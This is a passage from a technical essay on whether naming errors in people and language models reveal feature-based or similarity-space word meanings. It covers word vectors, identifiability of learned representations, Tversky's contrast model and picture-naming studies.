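| Mother | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Parent | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The right word wins both times, without any veto. The hyperonym problem is therefore fatal only to theories that treat features as a checklist.

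A language model doesn't use a checklist either. Suppose the output vector for "mother" is (1, 1, 1) on the same three features and the one for "parent" is (1.2, 1.2, 0). A hidden state of (1, 1, 1) gives "mother" a score of 3 and "parent" 2.4, while a hidden state of (1, 1, 0) gives them 2 and 2.4. Training can find lengths like these by itself, so the best argument against features in human speech hardly counts against features in a language model.

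Holistic concepts also fit language models badly for a more basic reason. LLaVA has about 32,000 tokens but only 5,120 numbers in a hidden state, so it can't give each token its own number, and all words have to share the same ones. Without features, the natural way to represent a word in such a system is as a point in the space those numbers define.

### How words that keep the same company end up close together

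Researchers were building similarity spaces from text long before the current language models. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) put forward one method, latent semantic analysis, as a theory of human word learning. It starts from a large table with a row for each word and a column for each passage. Each cell holds a reweighted count of how often the word occurs in the passage. A standard mathematical technique, singular value decomposition, then compresses each row to about 300 numbers while keeping as much of the pattern in the table as possible. "Cat" and "lion" end up close together if they occur in similar passages, even if they never occur in the same one.

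Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), reaches a similar result by prediction. One version is trained to predict the words around a given word. "Vet", "fur" and "fed" appear near both "cat" and "dog", so training pushes the vectors for "cat" and "dog" in similar directions.

A language model's output vectors get the same treatment. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the output vector of token *w* by

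$$\Delta u_w = \eta\,\big(y_w - P(w \mid h)\big)\,h$$

where *η* is a small step size and $y_w$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. The correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state. Every other token's vector moves away from it, and moves further if the model gave that token a high probability. Both "cat" and "lion" can follow "the animal stalked its prey and then the", so both vectors move towards the hidden states for contexts of that kind. Nobody has to tell the model that either animal is feline.

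As in any similarity space, applying a rotation *R* to all the output vectors and the last hidden state together changes no score:

$$(R\,u_w) \cdot (R\,h) = u_w \cdot h$$

The rotation shows only that a feature doesn't have to line up with one of the 5,120 numbers. It doesn't show that the space has no meaningful parts, as people sometimes conclude. If "domesticated" was a direction before the rotation, it is still a direction afterwards, with different coordinates.

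### Why noise produces neighbours

Similarity spaces give a very economical account of semantic substitution. Suppose all output vectors have length 1, the intact hidden state for a cat is *k* times the output vector for "cat", and damage adds random noise that is equally strong in every direction, with standard deviation *σ*. The chance that some other word *w* outscores "cat" is then

$$P(w \text{ outscores cat}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{k\,d_w}{2\sigma}\right)$$

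Here $d_w$ is the distance between the output vectors of the two words, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *k* = 1 and *σ* = 0.25, "lion" at a distance of 0.5 outscores "cat" about 16% of the time, and "table" at a distance of 1.3 about 0.5% of the time.

This formula includes the distance between the words but no properties of cats or lions. An intact model that picks its tokens by weighted random draw behaves much the same way. Under the same assumptions, the odds of drawing *w* rather than "cat" are $e^{-k d_w^2/2}$, which again depends only on distance. Distance is also enough to explain why a damaged model answers "corn" for peas.

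The similarity view has an advantage over the holistic theory because researchers can measure the distances in advance, from the vectors or from text, and then test whether they predict the errors. A theorist who sets link strengths by hand has much more freedom to fit the errors. Text also predicts some substitutions between words that aren't members of the same category. "Hot" and "cold" have opposite meanings but occur in nearly the same sentences, and "whiskers" often appears near "cat".

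The weak point of this view is its assumption that noise is equal in every direction, which guarantees that only distance matters. Real damage or a misleading context may push the hidden state much further in some directions than in others. Two words at the same distance from "cat" could then have very different chances of replacing it, and what those directions represent would matter.

### Learning that animals differ from plants before learning about canaries

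Distances between words explain why a model mistakenly picks a neighbour of the right word, but not why the neighbours so often belong to the same category. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, offer an explanation based on how networks learn.

They studied networks that learn which properties go with which items. Each item has its own input unit, so at the start a canary is no more like a salmon than like an oak. A layer of middle units, with no assigned meanings, connects the inputs to the outputs. The network is linear, meaning that each unit adds up its weighted inputs, so the equations for learning can be solved exactly.

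The solution uses singular value decomposition, as latent semantic analysis does, to split the table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength. The network learns stronger patterns first, and the time it takes to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength.

A small example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose shows why broad distinctions are learned first. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals). The pattern common to all four has a strength of 2.6. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 1.7, because it involves several items and properties. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1, so they take about 1.7 times as long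 to learn as the contrast between animals and plants.

If the stages didn't overlap, the network's output for "canary" would change as follows:

| What the network has learned | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals versus plants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

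In the middle row, the outputs for "salmon" and "canary" are identical. A network that had to name the canary at this stage could easily choose "salmon", but would be unlikely to choose "oak". It would also be more wrong about whether salmon can fly, because its output for that property has risen from a quarter to a half. Saxe and colleagues compare temporary mistakes like this to young children's belief that worms have bones.

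Even after a language model has finished training, it may still be at something like the middle stage of training for things its training text rarely mentions. For example, it could have learned that an obscure animal is a bird but not which kind. This is plausible, but a linear network trained on a handful of items can't establish it for a model with dozens of layers.

The theory also supports the similarity view less than it first appears to. Consistent with the earlier calculation, an example can use a cat, a lion, a dog and a wolf. All four share one property, the two felines share two more, and the two canines share two others. The domesticated pair, the cat and dog, share one further property, and the wild pair, the lion and wolf, share another. The common pattern has a strength of 3.2, the contrast between felines and canines has 2, and the contrast between domesticated and wild animals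 has 1.4. The only other possible contrast, the cat and wolf against the lion and dog, has a strength of zero.

So this network first learns to tell felines from canines, and for a while can't tell a cat from a lion. Then it learns "domesticated" as a single pattern that separates the cat from the lion and the dog from the wolf in the same way. Nobody built this factorial arrangement into the network. Whether a network learns one depends on the properties of the things it learns about. Real data are messier, and the patterns that the decomposition finds may be blends that match no English word, but a network that starts without features can still learn them.

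### What the similarity view would have to give up

Errors that change a single property are consistent with the similarity view. A word's nearest neighbours usually differ from it in only a few ways, so a random error will often look like the loss of one feature. Errors count against the view only if the same change recurs across words, as the feature account predicts, even when other words are closer to the original, as when "dog" becomes "wolf" despite having nearer neighbours.

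Holistic concepts would explain that poorly. The links from CAT to LION and from DOG to WOLF are separate, so there is no reason for both to strengthen together. A supporter of the holistic view could add a node for DOMESTICATED and let it influence word choice in both cases, but the speaker would then be using a feature to choose words, even if the theory didn't call it one.

If a similarity space contained a consistent direction for a property, the claim that only closeness matters would be false. Word2vec provides some evidence of such directions. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". This well-known result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the usual test excludes the three words in the question as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed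 that without this restriction the nearest word is often one of those three. In that case, the step from "man" to "woman" has hardly moved the point, and "queen" may be chosen largely because it was already close to "king".

Even if a property had a reliable direction in the model, supporters of the similarity view could accept the factorial arrangement and still deny that the model has separable components, at least until an intervention on that direction changed that one property in the model's answers for many different words. Even then, they could claim that the model learned its features from the contexts in which words appear, and a supporter of features has no reason to reject that claim.

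## The view that errors alone cannot decide

Supporters of the third position accept that a model might keep "domesticated" as a separate component of meaning, or might represent meanings only as points in a space. They claim that two models could differ in this way and still give every word the same probability in every context. No one could then tell the models apart by their answers, however many were recorded.

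### One confusion table, many codes

A token's score is $u_w\cdot h$, the product of its output vector and the last hidden state. Take any invertible matrix *A*, meaning any rotation, stretch or skew of the space that one can undo. Multiply every hidden state by *A*, and multiply every output vector by $A^{-\top}$, the transpose of the inverse of *A*. Then

$$(A^{-\top}u_w)\cdot(Ah) = u_w^{\top}A^{-1}A\,h = u_w\cdot h$$

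$$\frac{e^{(A^{-\top}u_w)\cdot(Ah)}}{\sum_v e^{(A^{-\top}u_v)\cdot(Ah)}} = \frac{e^{u_w\cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{u_v\cdot h}} = P(w\mid h)$$

The change to the output vectors cancels the change to the hidden states, so every probability stays the same. The rotation *R* described earlier is the special case in which $A^{-\top}$ equals *A*. (Real models normalise the last hidden state before scoring, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) sets out, so *h* here is the state after that step.)

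An example with four animals and two axes shows what this means for features. In the original code below, the first number is +1 for felines and −1 for canines, and the second is +1 for domestic animals and −1 for wild ones. The rotated code is the same four points turned by 45 degrees.

| | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| dog | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| lion | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
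| wolf | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Suppose the hidden state for each animal equals its output vector. When the correct word is "cat", the original code gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" and "lion" 0, and "wolf" −2. These scores produce the same probabilities as the earlier example with three features, about 78%, 10%, 10% and 1%. In the rotated code, "cat" scores 1.41 × 1.41, which is 2, and the other three scores are also 0, 0 and −2. The scores match for the other three animals too, so the two codes have exactly the same confusion table.

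But the rotated code has no number for "domestic". Its first axis runs from dog to lion, with cat and wolf at zero, and its second runs from wolf to cat, with dog and lion at zero. Nobody would list either axis as a component of what the words mean.

The similarity view has the same problem, because *A* can skew the space as well as rotate it. One skew moves the output vectors to (1, 0) for cat, (−1, 2) for dog, (1, −2) for lion and (−1, 0) for wolf, and moves the hidden state for a cat to (2, 1). The scores are still 2, 0, 0 and −2. But wolf and lion are now both 2 units from cat, and dog is 2.8 units away. Someone who measured these distances would expect "wolf" to be a common error for "cat", but it is still the rarest. So errors determine neither the axes nor the distances between words.

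A researcher measuring distances must also choose which vectors to use. Many models learn one vector for each token as input and a separate one as output. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared the two in several such models and found them largely at right angles to each other. A neat arrangement of animals among the input vectors is therefore poor evidence about the output vectors, which the model uses to choose between "cat" and "lion".

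### What the errors can still test

Some things do survive every choice of *A*. In the skewed code, the step from cat to lion is (0, −2), and so is the step from dog to wolf. Two matching steps stay matched however one rotates, stretches or skews the space. A factorial arrangement therefore leaves a mark on the probabilities that no change of code can remove:

$$\frac{P(\text{wolf})}{P(\text{cat})} = \frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{cat})}\times\frac{P(\text{lion})}{P(\text{cat})}$$

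The feature view predicts that double errors follow this product rule. For the third position, it matters whether the rule also implies the arrangement. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that it does, with one qualification. The step between two tokens is parallel to the step between two others if and only if the log odds within the two pairs stay in a fixed proportion to each other in every context. The product rule is the case where the steps also have the same length.

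An arbitrary arrangement need not follow the product rule. Suppose each animal has its own axis, as in a crude version of holistic concepts, and the hidden state for a cat is 2 on the cat axis and 0 on the others. Then "dog", "lion" and "wolf" are each 0.135 times as likely as "cat", and "wolf" is about seven times as likely as it would be under the product rule.

The steps only have to be parallel in the part of the space that affects the scores, so a holistic theorist can still explain why a model passes the test. The model can have one axis per animal, in the order cat, dog, lion, wolf, and a hidden state of (2, 0, 0, −2) for a cat. The scores are then 2, 0, 0 and −2 again, and if the other three states follow the same pattern, the product rule holds everywhere. The output vectors of this model have no factorial arrangement, but its hidden states do. Passing the test therefore shows that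 the properties combine systematically somewhere before the output, but not where.

Failing the test can also mislead, because a confusion table combines many attempts. Suppose half of a model's attempts at "cat" go normally, while in the other half it loses both properties and picks one of the four animals at random. Each half obeys the rule, but in the combined row "wolf" is 0.26 times as likely as "cat", where the rule predicts 0.12. To test the rule properly, researchers need the probabilities for one context at a time. They can read these directly from a language model, but not from a patient.

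So a confusion table, or better still a set of probabilities, can support the claim that a code has a factorial arrangement, but not that it has separable components. This is because the original and rotated codes obey the product rule equally well, even though only the original has a component for "domestic".

### What damage adds

Damage seems to offer a way round this. If someone sets one number of the cat's hidden state to zero, the two codes no longer behave alike:

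| Code | Number set to zero | cat | lion | dog | wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | domestic/wild | 44% | 44% | 6% | 6% |
| Original | feline/canine | 44% | 6% | 44% | 6% |
| Rotated | first (dog to lion) | 78% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Rotated | second (wolf to cat) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The original code loses one property at a time, as the feature view predicts. But in the rotated code, the cat's first number is already zero, so removing it has no effect, while removing the second number removes all the model's information about the cat. Without that second number, the rotated model can't name cats or wolves but still names dogs and lions as well as before.

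We can infer the original code from a patient who says "lion" for "cat" and "wolf" for "dog" only if we assume that the damage removes one axis at a time. If damage to the rotated model instead shifts the cat's state from (0, 1.41) to (0.71, 0.71), the model produces 44% "cat" and 44% "lion", as if it had lost a "domestic" component that it never had. The errors only constrain the combination of code and damage, and a neurologist doesn't know in advance how a stroke lines up with a patient's mental axes.

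Even when researchers damage a language model deliberately and know what they did to it, they learn nothing about the axes from noise that is equally strong in every direction. Such noise forms a round cloud that looks the same when rotated about the hidden state. To distinguish the two codes, researchers have to damage one direction at a time, which tests the model's internals as well as its errors.

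### Assumptions that pick out the axes

Psychologists faced this problem decades before language models, when they tried to infer the features of objects from people's judgments of how similar the objects are. Rotating the axes also leaves those similarities unchanged, so the psychologists had to add assumptions until only one set of axes fitted.

In *Additive clustering* (1979), Shepard and Arabie assumed that each item either has a feature or lacks it, and that each feature which two items share adds a fixed amount to their similarity:

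$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk} + c$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is 1 if item *i* has feature *k* and 0 if it doesn't, $w_k$ is the non-negative weight of feature *k*, and *c* is a constant. A feature is then a cluster of items, and clusters can overlap.

Under these assumptions, the similarities between the four animals determine which features they share. The similarity of two animals can be taken as the product of their vectors, which is 0 for cat and lion, cat and dog, dog and wolf, and lion and wolf, and −2 for cat and wolf and for dog and lion. If *c* is set to −2, the lowest value, no cluster can contain both the cat and the wolf, because a shared feature would raise their similarity above −2. The same is true of the dog and the lion. This leaves four clusters with more than one member, each with a weight of 2: {cat, lion} (felines), {dog, wolf} (canines), {cat, dog} (domestic animals) and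 {lion, wolf} (wild animals). The rotated axes are ruled out because an animal can't have 1.41 or −1.41 of a feature.

However, the method finds features whether or not there are any. Suppose four animals, numbered from smallest to largest, differ only in size, at equal intervals, and the similarity of any two is 3 minus the number of steps between them. The clusters {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each with a weight of 1, reproduce every similarity exactly. A researcher could label them "not huge", "not tiny", "small" and "large" and conclude that people store four separate features of size, even though the data came from a single scale.

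Clustering also has more practical problems. The researcher has to decide how many clusters to allow. Finding the best set of clusters is a hard search problem, and the usual algorithms don't guarantee an optimal answer. The results also depend on the assumption that only shared features count toward similarity. In some variants, two items become more similar when they both lack a feature, and the same judgments can then yield different clusters.

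Newer work replaces all-or-nothing features with graded ones and uses far more data. People see three objects and choose the one that is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a set of 1,450,119 such triplets drawn from 1,854 objects, from aardvark to zucchini, which is still only about 0.13% of the possible combinations. The fitting method gives object *i* a list of numbers $x_i$ and treats the chance that *k* is the odd one out as

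$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

It adds two restrictions. No number can be negative, and a penalty on the total keeps most of them at or near zero (sparsity).

If each animal has one number each for feline, canine, domestic and wild, the cat is (1, 0, 1, 0), the lion (1, 0, 0, 1) and the wolf (0, 1, 0, 1). The cat and lion are both feline, the lion and wolf are both wild, and the cat and wolf share no property. The formula gives the cat and the wolf each a 42% chance of being the odd one out, and the lion 16%. On the feline and domestic axes, the lion is (1, 0) and the dog is (0, 1), so rotating these axes slightly in either direction gives one of the two animals a negative number. Non-negativity is therefore enough to fix those axes in this example. If every object had some of both properties, a small rotation would leave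 every number non-negative, and the method would have to rely on sparsity to fix the axes.

Sparsity alone is an unreliable guide to which axes are meaningful. Every animal has two non-zero numbers in the original two-number code but only one in the rotated code, so a search for the sparsest description would choose the rotated code, whose axes are not meaningful. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder with enough spare directions could describe each animal most sparsely by giving it its own direction. Describing items by shared properties becomes more efficient only when there are many more items than directions.

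Hebart and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, found 49 dimensions in people's odd-one-out choices. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports a larger, later collection of 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues (2025) had the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and the picture-reading model Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 make the same kind of choice about the same 1,854 objects, then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices and 66 to people's. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, and they aligned well with the human ones and with activity in brain areas that respond selectively to categories such as faces and places.

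This is good evidence that the models' judgments resemble people's, but much weaker evidence that either the models or people have 66 separable components. The fitting method can only return dimensions whose values are non-negative and mostly zero, and those tend to be easy to name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists human dimensions such as "animal-related" and "food-related", but also "wood-related or brown", "tools or elongated" and "decay-related or grainy". Wooden things are often brown, so one number can represent both. We can't tell from the choices whether that number stands for one property or two.

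The choices don't seem to require features. People might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but pair milk with wine when the third object is wine. Fixed distances explain this change as well as a shift in attention to different features does, provided milk is closer to wine than to a tomato. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) asked people which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, using 30 items. A three-dimensional map fitted only to get the distances right predicted 75% of the choices held back for testing, which was as often as people agreed with one another. Features therefore had nothing predictable left to explain, at least with so few items.

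Similarities from a language model did less well with the 1,854 objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used them to predict the human odd-one-out choices, and their accuracy stayed below the ceiling of about 68% set by disagreement between people. But the people had looked at pictures and the model had learned from text, so the shortfall may have nothing to do with a lack of features.

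### What the outputs do settle

The algebra shows that a model's outputs leave *A* undetermined, but not whether they leave anything else undetermined. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under a fairly mild condition they don't, which is more encouraging for people who study errors. If two models of this type give identical probabilities in every context, then some invertible matrix converts the hidden states of one into those of the other, and another does the same for their output vectors.

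The proof uses only odds. The log odds of one token against another equal the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between the tokens' output vectors. In the original code, cat minus lion is (0, 2), so the log odds of "cat" over "lion" are twice the domestic/wild number. Cat minus dog is (2, 0), so the log odds of "cat" over "dog" are twice the feline/canine number. For a normal cat both log odds are 2, so the hidden state must be (1, 1). Someone who did the same calculation with the rotated output vectors would get (0, 1.41), which is (1, 1) multiplied by a fixed matrix.

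The condition is that the vocabulary supplies as many independent differences as the hidden state has numbers. LLaVA has enough tokens for this, about six for every number in its hidden state.

Roeder and colleagues also checked how far the result holds when the outputs aren't identical. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and looked for linear maps between the models' hidden states. The match was much closer at the last layer, which the theorem covers, than at three earlier layers outside its scope.

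The theorem implies that if a linear probe can read "domesticated" from one of two equivalent models, a probe with suitably adjusted weights can read it from the other. Marconato and colleagues extended the theory to models with hidden states of different sizes and showed that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none. Behaviour can therefore establish whether a property is linearly readable, but not whether the model has a separate part for that property, because a probe with adjusted weights can also read it from the rotated code.

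They also noticed a reason to be less pessimistic. A model's outputs guarantee parallel steps only in the part of the space that affects the scores, and the rest of each vector could distort those steps without changing the scores. Yet researchers who plot the full vectors keep finding parallel steps. Either the vocabulary is varied enough to use the whole space, or something in the models' training or design makes their codes more regular than the outputs require. If so, some of the rival codes are theoretically possible but never occur in practice. This is probably the best reply to the third position, though it needs evidence from inside models about which codes training produces.

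These theorems also hold only for models with identical outputs, which real models never have. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) examines models whose outputs are merely close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each word by its probability, so large relative changes to very unlikely words hardly count. Two models can be arbitrarily close by this measure without any linear map between their hidden states.

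Their experiment used pictures of birds and image classifiers instead of language models. They trained a "teacher" network to recognise 33 kinds of bird and to make attributes such as crest colour readable from its internal representation. "Student" networks then learned to imitate the teacher's probabilities for the kinds of bird. Students trained with the usual measure classified 93% of the pictures correctly, compared with the teacher's 91%. But a linear probe identified the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 92% in the teacher and 3% by guessing. Students trained to match all of the teacher's scores, including those for very unlikely birds, classified the pictures about as well, and the probe identified the attribute 72% to 75% of the time.

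This result is awkward for anyone who studies errors, because the evidence about internal structure is in the answers that a model hardly ever gives. The four animals are a small example. Halving the probability of either "wolf" or "lion" for a cat breaks the product rule by a factor of two, but the change to "wolf" is only about an eighth as large by the Kullback–Leibler measure. The change to "wolf" would probably not show up in a confusion table built from a few hundred answers.

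In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate the question of whether independent training runs arrive at the same representation from the question of whether that representation matches the real properties of what it represents. They proved that runs with the same outputs have approximately the same representations in earlier layers, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts, as long as the later layers don't distort distances too much. To remove the rotation, they used independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are statistically independent.

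Independent component analysis only partly aligned two separately trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-160M. Matching the copies number by number left an average error of 0.219, on a scale where 1 is the full width of the representation. The researchers found the best rotation by comparing the copies directly, which reduced the error to 0.150. Independent component analysis, which has to find the axes in each copy separately, reduced the error only to 0.202, about a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation.

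Even if the method succeeded completely, it would show only that the copies had the same axes, not that those axes were semantic features. Because the method assumes that the axes are independent, its result also depends on how often each word occurs. If the four animals are equally common, being feline is independent of being domestic, and the method should recover the original code. If cats and wolves appear in the text more often than dogs and lions, the two properties are correlated. The method returns only uncorrelated axes, so it could not recover these properties, even from a model that had a separate number for each.

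## Error patterns that distance alone explains poorly

Errors can't reveal which axes a model uses, but they may still show that distance isn't the whole explanation. Any distance obeys three rules. Nothing is closer to a point than the point itself. The distance from cat to lion equals the distance from lion to cat. The distance from *a* to *c* can't exceed the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c* (the triangle inequality). If people or models confuse items purely because they are close together, the confusions should follow these rules too.

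In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) doubted that similarity has all three properties of distance. In some recognition experiments, people identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. The triangle inequality looks doubtful for countries. Jamaica is like Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. Tversky had the most evidence against symmetry. He asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they would rather use, and 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea".

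### Tversky's contrast model

Tversky proposed replacing distances with sets of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of objects *a* and *b*, his contrast model gives the similarity of *a* to *b* as

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

Here *A*∩*B* is the set of features the objects share, *A*−*B* contains those that only *a* has, and *B*−*A* those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are weights. Tversky assumed that people focus more on the thing they are comparing than on the thing they compare it to, which makes *α* larger than *β*.

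For example, a block letter E has the three lines of an F plus one more. If each shared line adds 1 to the similarity, each line found only in the first letter subtracts 0.8, and each line found only in the second subtracts 0.2, then the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2, or 2.8. The similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8, or 2.2.

Tversky and Yoav Cohen tested this prediction on 32 people's confusions between letters. In each trial, a person saw two letters in succession, each for about a millisecond, and pressed a key to show whether they were the same. The person knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. People wrongly judged the letters to be the same 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained all the lines of the standard. Nobody had to name a letter, so a habit of answering "E" can't explain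 the difference. Tversky found a similar asymmetry in older data on Morse code. Of 555 pairs of signals with different lengths, people confused 336 more often when the shorter signal came first and 181 more often when the longer signal came first.

These results rule out a space in which the chance of confusing two items depends only on the distance between them. They are much weaker evidence for features, because the contrast model's asymmetry comes from its weights. If *α* equals *β*, the model is symmetric. If *θ* is also zero, dissimilarity is the weighted number of features on which two objects differ, which is itself a distance.

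Tversky also used "feature" very broadly. His definition covers even tones that differ only in loudness, since each tone can have all the features of the quieter ones plus some more. He thought people compile a list of features for the task at hand from much richer knowledge, so the list need not match how they store a concept. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging what is similar to what. If so, explaining similarity by features is circular.

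### How a symmetric space can produce asymmetric errors

In word association, where people say the first word that comes to mind, "leopard" prompts "tiger" more often than "tiger" prompts "leopard". The usual explanation is that "tiger" comes to mind more easily because it is a more common word. Tversky accepted that this matters, but noted that the explanation works less well when people choose from a fixed set of answers.

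Even with a fixed set, asymmetry can arise because some items have more neighbours than others. Suppose the chance of answering *j* for *i* is *j*'s share of the total similarity to *i*:

$$P(j\mid i) = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_k s_{ik}}$$

In a simple example, a piano sits at the centre of a flat map, with a harp and three other less typical instruments one unit away to the north, south, east and west. Similarity falls with distance *d* as $0.3^{d^2}$, so it is 1 between an instrument and itself, and 0.3 between the piano and the harp. If people choose names in proportion to similarity, they call the harp a piano 20% of the time but call the piano a harp only 14% of the time. The distance is the same in both directions, but the piano has more near neighbours whose names could replace its own.

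Unequal vector lengths can also make a language model's errors asymmetric. Suppose the output vector for "tiger" is (2, 0), the one for "leopard" is (1, 1), and the hidden state for each animal equals its output vector. If the model can choose only between these two words, both score 2 for a leopard, so it answers "tiger" half the time. For a tiger, "tiger" scores 4 and "leopard" scores 2, so the model answers "leopard" 12% of the time. If the vector for "leopard" were (1, 0.9), "tiger" would be the more likely answer even for a leopard. Neither vector needs to have meaningful parts. The similarity view can therefore accommodate asymmetry, whether it comes from unequal numbers of near neighbours or from unequal vector lengths.

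Items that are the nearest neighbour of many others provide a more demanding test. On a flat map, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five others. *Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces* (Tversky and Hutchinson, 1986) examined 100 sets of similarity data. Most of the perceptual data fell within geometric limits of this kind, but many of the conceptual data didn't, especially when a category name such as "fruit" appeared among its members. The contrast model explains this easily, because "fruit" has few features of its own that would reduce its similarity to the other members.

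But such limits are strict only when the space has few dimensions. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, like that of LLaVA's hidden states, one can put a point at the centre and two more on each axis, one unit away on either side. The central point is then the nearest neighbour of all 10,240 others, since those are at least 1.41 units from each other. A similarity account of a language model is therefore consistent with one word replacing a great many others.

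Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*, made the case against a single space from word associations. "Asteroid" goes with "belt" and "belt" goes with "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" have almost nothing to do with each other. They replaced points with topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts:

$$P(w_2\mid w_1)=\sum_z P(w_2\mid z)\,P(z\mid w_1)$$

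A topic model infers a topic *z* from the first word and predicts the second word from that topic. "Belt" can belong to a topic about space and another about clothing without bringing the two topics closer together. Topics predicted people's word associations better than latent semantic analysis did. But a topic is not a semantic feature like "feline". A language model also doesn't have to represent "belt" as a single point, because its hidden state depends on the surrounding words. "Belt" in a sentence about asteroids can be far from "belt" in a sentence about trousers.

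### Why people say "piano" for a harp

Lampe and colleagues (2024), in *Why is a flamingo named as pelican and asparagus as celery?*, studied actual naming errors rather than judgments or associations. They asked 78 young adults to name 297 photographs quickly, ideally starting within 600 milliseconds. People got 78% right and made semantic errors on 15%. The researchers analysed 1,966 wrong answers, using lists of features that other people had written for each word.

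| Measure | How the researchers calculated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | How widely other members of the category share the word's features | Errors were more typical than their targets |
| Number of features | How many features people listed for the word | Errors had about 0.6 more than their targets |
| Similarity | Overlap between the lists for error and target, minus the target's average overlap with its near neighbours | Errors were slightly less similar (−0.06), with no difference for errors from the target's own category |

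Chance would produce the opposite result for the number of features, because on average only 38% of words in the database had more features than the target.

A feature account explains the typical errors by the order in which features activate. A hurried speaker who sees a harp activates the general features of musical instruments before those specific to harps, and the general features fit "piano" better. But Lampe and colleagues point out that an account based on whole concepts could also explain these errors. Each instrument might be linked to a node for its category, with stronger links for typical instruments, and the number of features listed for a concept might reflect how many links it has.

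The map with the piano at its centre also produces errors that favour the typical instrument. If people see its five instruments equally often, they replace a less typical instrument with the piano about three times for every two replacements in the other direction. A word with more features would have a longer vector if each feature added length, but vectors can differ in length for other reasons too.

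The similarity result seems to count more heavily against the distance account, which predicts that the closest neighbour should be produced most often, but the comparison is a strict test. The researchers counted a word as a near neighbour only if its overlap with the target was above 0.4 (on a scale where identical lists score 1), whereas an error could be any word in the database. Errors still had an average overlap of 0.44, or 0.50 within the target's category. Mirman (2011), whose results Lampe and colleagues summarise, found that people with aphasia and hurried healthy speakers both produced near neighbours more often than chance would predict. So distance seems to largely determine which words are candidates, and other properties of the words help determine which one the speaker says.

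The feature lists may also hide some of the effect of distance. "Pen" and "pencil" have an overlap of only 0.12, because people who describe a pen tend to mention what sets it apart, such as ink, and leave out much of what it shares with a pencil. Saying "pen" for a pencil therefore counts as a distant error, although most people would consider it a close one. The typicality scores and feature counts come from the same lists, so they are imperfect for the same reason.

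*Can the humped animal's knee conceal its name?* tried to separate shared features from distinctive ones, using naming times instead of errors. In its first experiment, 50 students named pictures while ignoring a printed word. For a picture of a pigeon, the word might be "sparrow" or "canary". The researchers matched the two kinds of word for overall similarity to the target, but words like "canary" named something that also had an obvious distinguishing feature. Both kinds slowed naming about equally, as expected if only overall similarity matters.

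A later experiment used parts of the pictured object. "Knee" slowed people down when they named a camel with visible knees, at least when the word appeared 150 milliseconds before the picture, but "hump" didn't. This is probably because many animals have knees, so "knee" also activates the camel's competitors. A single number for how close "knee" is to "camel" wouldn't capture this difference. Links from "knee" to many whole animals would explain the result as well as shared features do, so it is stronger evidence against distance than for features.

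### Why a swapped property is better evidence than a resemblance

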